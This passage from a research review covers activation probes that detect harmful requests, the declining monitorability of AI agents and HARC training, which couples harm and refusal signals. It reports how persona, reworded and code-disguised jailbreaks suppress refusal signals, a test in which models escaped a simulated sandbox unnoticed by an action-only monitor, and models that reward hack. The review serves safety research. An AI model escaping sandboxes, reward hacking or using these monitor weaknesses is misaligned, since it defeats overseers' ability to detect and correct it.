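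| Missed, attacks built up over a conversation | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 50 harmful tokens that each score 10, and the rest score zero, the average is only 0.0006. The selected probe instead takes the highest average in any window of ten tokens, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score. But a longer prompt is also more likely to produce a high score by chance. Two other probes that relied on maximum scores raised false alarms on 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

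The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifier. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 12% of the probe's alarms would be correct, given its error rates for short requests. Using the probe for most requests and sending the least certain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainty is wide. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

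### Why monitors that read text may not be enough

Anthropic's and Google's probes are designed to detect misuse by people. Developers also want to notice when an AI agent itself does something harmful or unauthorised. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical approach, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. This works less well if agents can do more without writing down their reasoning.

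In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), gives figures from two tests. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. In the second, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try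 in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Anthropic's usual safeguards were switched off for this test.

Probes are attractive here because they work without written reasoning. But these results do not show that a probe would have caught the escapes, and a probe trained on harmful requests might not respond to an agent that misbehaves during a legitimate task. Detecting that misbehaviour calls for a probe trained on the agent's own conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and says its probes can detect it in real time.

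### Is one early reading a single point of failure?

If a single signal in the middle layers determines whether a model refuses, the later layers will not stop a request that fails to produce that signal. Frank's results with altered prompts are consistent with this, because the models mostly stopped refusing when their usual mid-layer signal was weak. A monitor that reads the same signal would also tend to miss the requests that the model wrongly answers, which are the most important ones to catch.

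One reply is that refusal is spread over many components. In Phi-4-mini, removing the gate head alone barely affected refusals, while changing ten heads stopped most of them. When Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at a middle layer, most refusals survived. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies that find several refusal-related directions, including ones for role play and hypothetical questions.

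But spreading refusal over many components helps only if they can fail independently. Suppose that ten heads each miss 30% of harmful requests, and that one head is enough to trigger a refusal. If their misses are independent, all ten fail on about six harmful requests in a million. If all ten depend on a harm signal that is absent from 5% of those requests, they all fail on at least 5%, and adding more heads that depend on the same signal would not bring the rate below that.

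A monitor with ten probes on neighbouring layers may work little better than one with a single probe if the model never represented the request as harmful. Anthropic's system is better protected against this failure because it also checks the answer as the model generates it and uses a classifier outside the model.

### Training harm and refusal signals to occur together

Like random-depth training for looped models, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) changes the model instead of adding a monitor. Chua and colleagues first measured a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the control token after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stayed between about 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the layers, with no strong peak in the middle.

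At layer 27 of Llama, successful jailbreaks affected the harm and refusal signals in different ways. Prompts that gave the model a persona still produced the harm signal but suppressed the refusal signal. Reworded requests produced the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and requests disguised as code produced neither. The model answered the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was active, so anyone monitoring the refusal direction can't assume that an active signal means the model will refuse.

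The harm signal returned while the model wrote its harmful answers, strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for the code prompts. Some of this is expected, because the text itself was now harmful and Chua and colleagues measured each group at the token where its signal peaked. The result still suggests that a monitor could catch some requests during the answer that it missed in the prompt.

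HARC trains a small set of added weights to strengthen both signals on harmful prompts. If a is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harm direction, and b is the same for the refusal direction, the training penalties are

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)

harmless prompt: max(0, a) + max(0, b)

A harmful prompt with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, which training can remove by raising b to 0.5. Similar penalties apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

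These penalties push each signal up separately on harmful prompts. The signals should therefore occur together more often, but despite HARC's name, the penalties do not directly link them, and a model could satisfy both without harm detection causing refusal. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the targeted layers (25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen) and closer in the layers above, while their similarity changed little in the layers below. The new refusals might not originate in the targeted layers, because the added weights could also alter earlier ones.

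Chua and colleagues tested the models with four jailbreak methods. GPT-4o scored the answers, which the table shows on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance):

| Model and training | Average jailbreak score | Score on code jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on refusals | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
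| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on refusals | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

HARC made both models safer without making them refuse more of these harmless requests, and their average scores on general ability tests barely changed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average jailbreak score fell from 0.618 to 0.064.

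The comparison with refusal training alone exaggerates the contribution of the two signals, because HARC also has the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts. With that term but no signal penalties, Llama's average score on three of the jailbreak methods was 0.233. Adding the penalties lowered it to 0.120 when they covered only the prompt, 0.113 when they covered only the answer and 0.120 when they covered both. Strengthening the signals therefore helps, but covering both positions made Llama no more robust than covering one. The clearest benefit of covering both was fewer unnecessary refusals, especially in Qwen.

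Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works, and they found that anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with little data. HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has. After training, activations on the code jailbreaks still resembled those on harmless prompts, so a monitor that read the same directions would probably miss many of these requests too.
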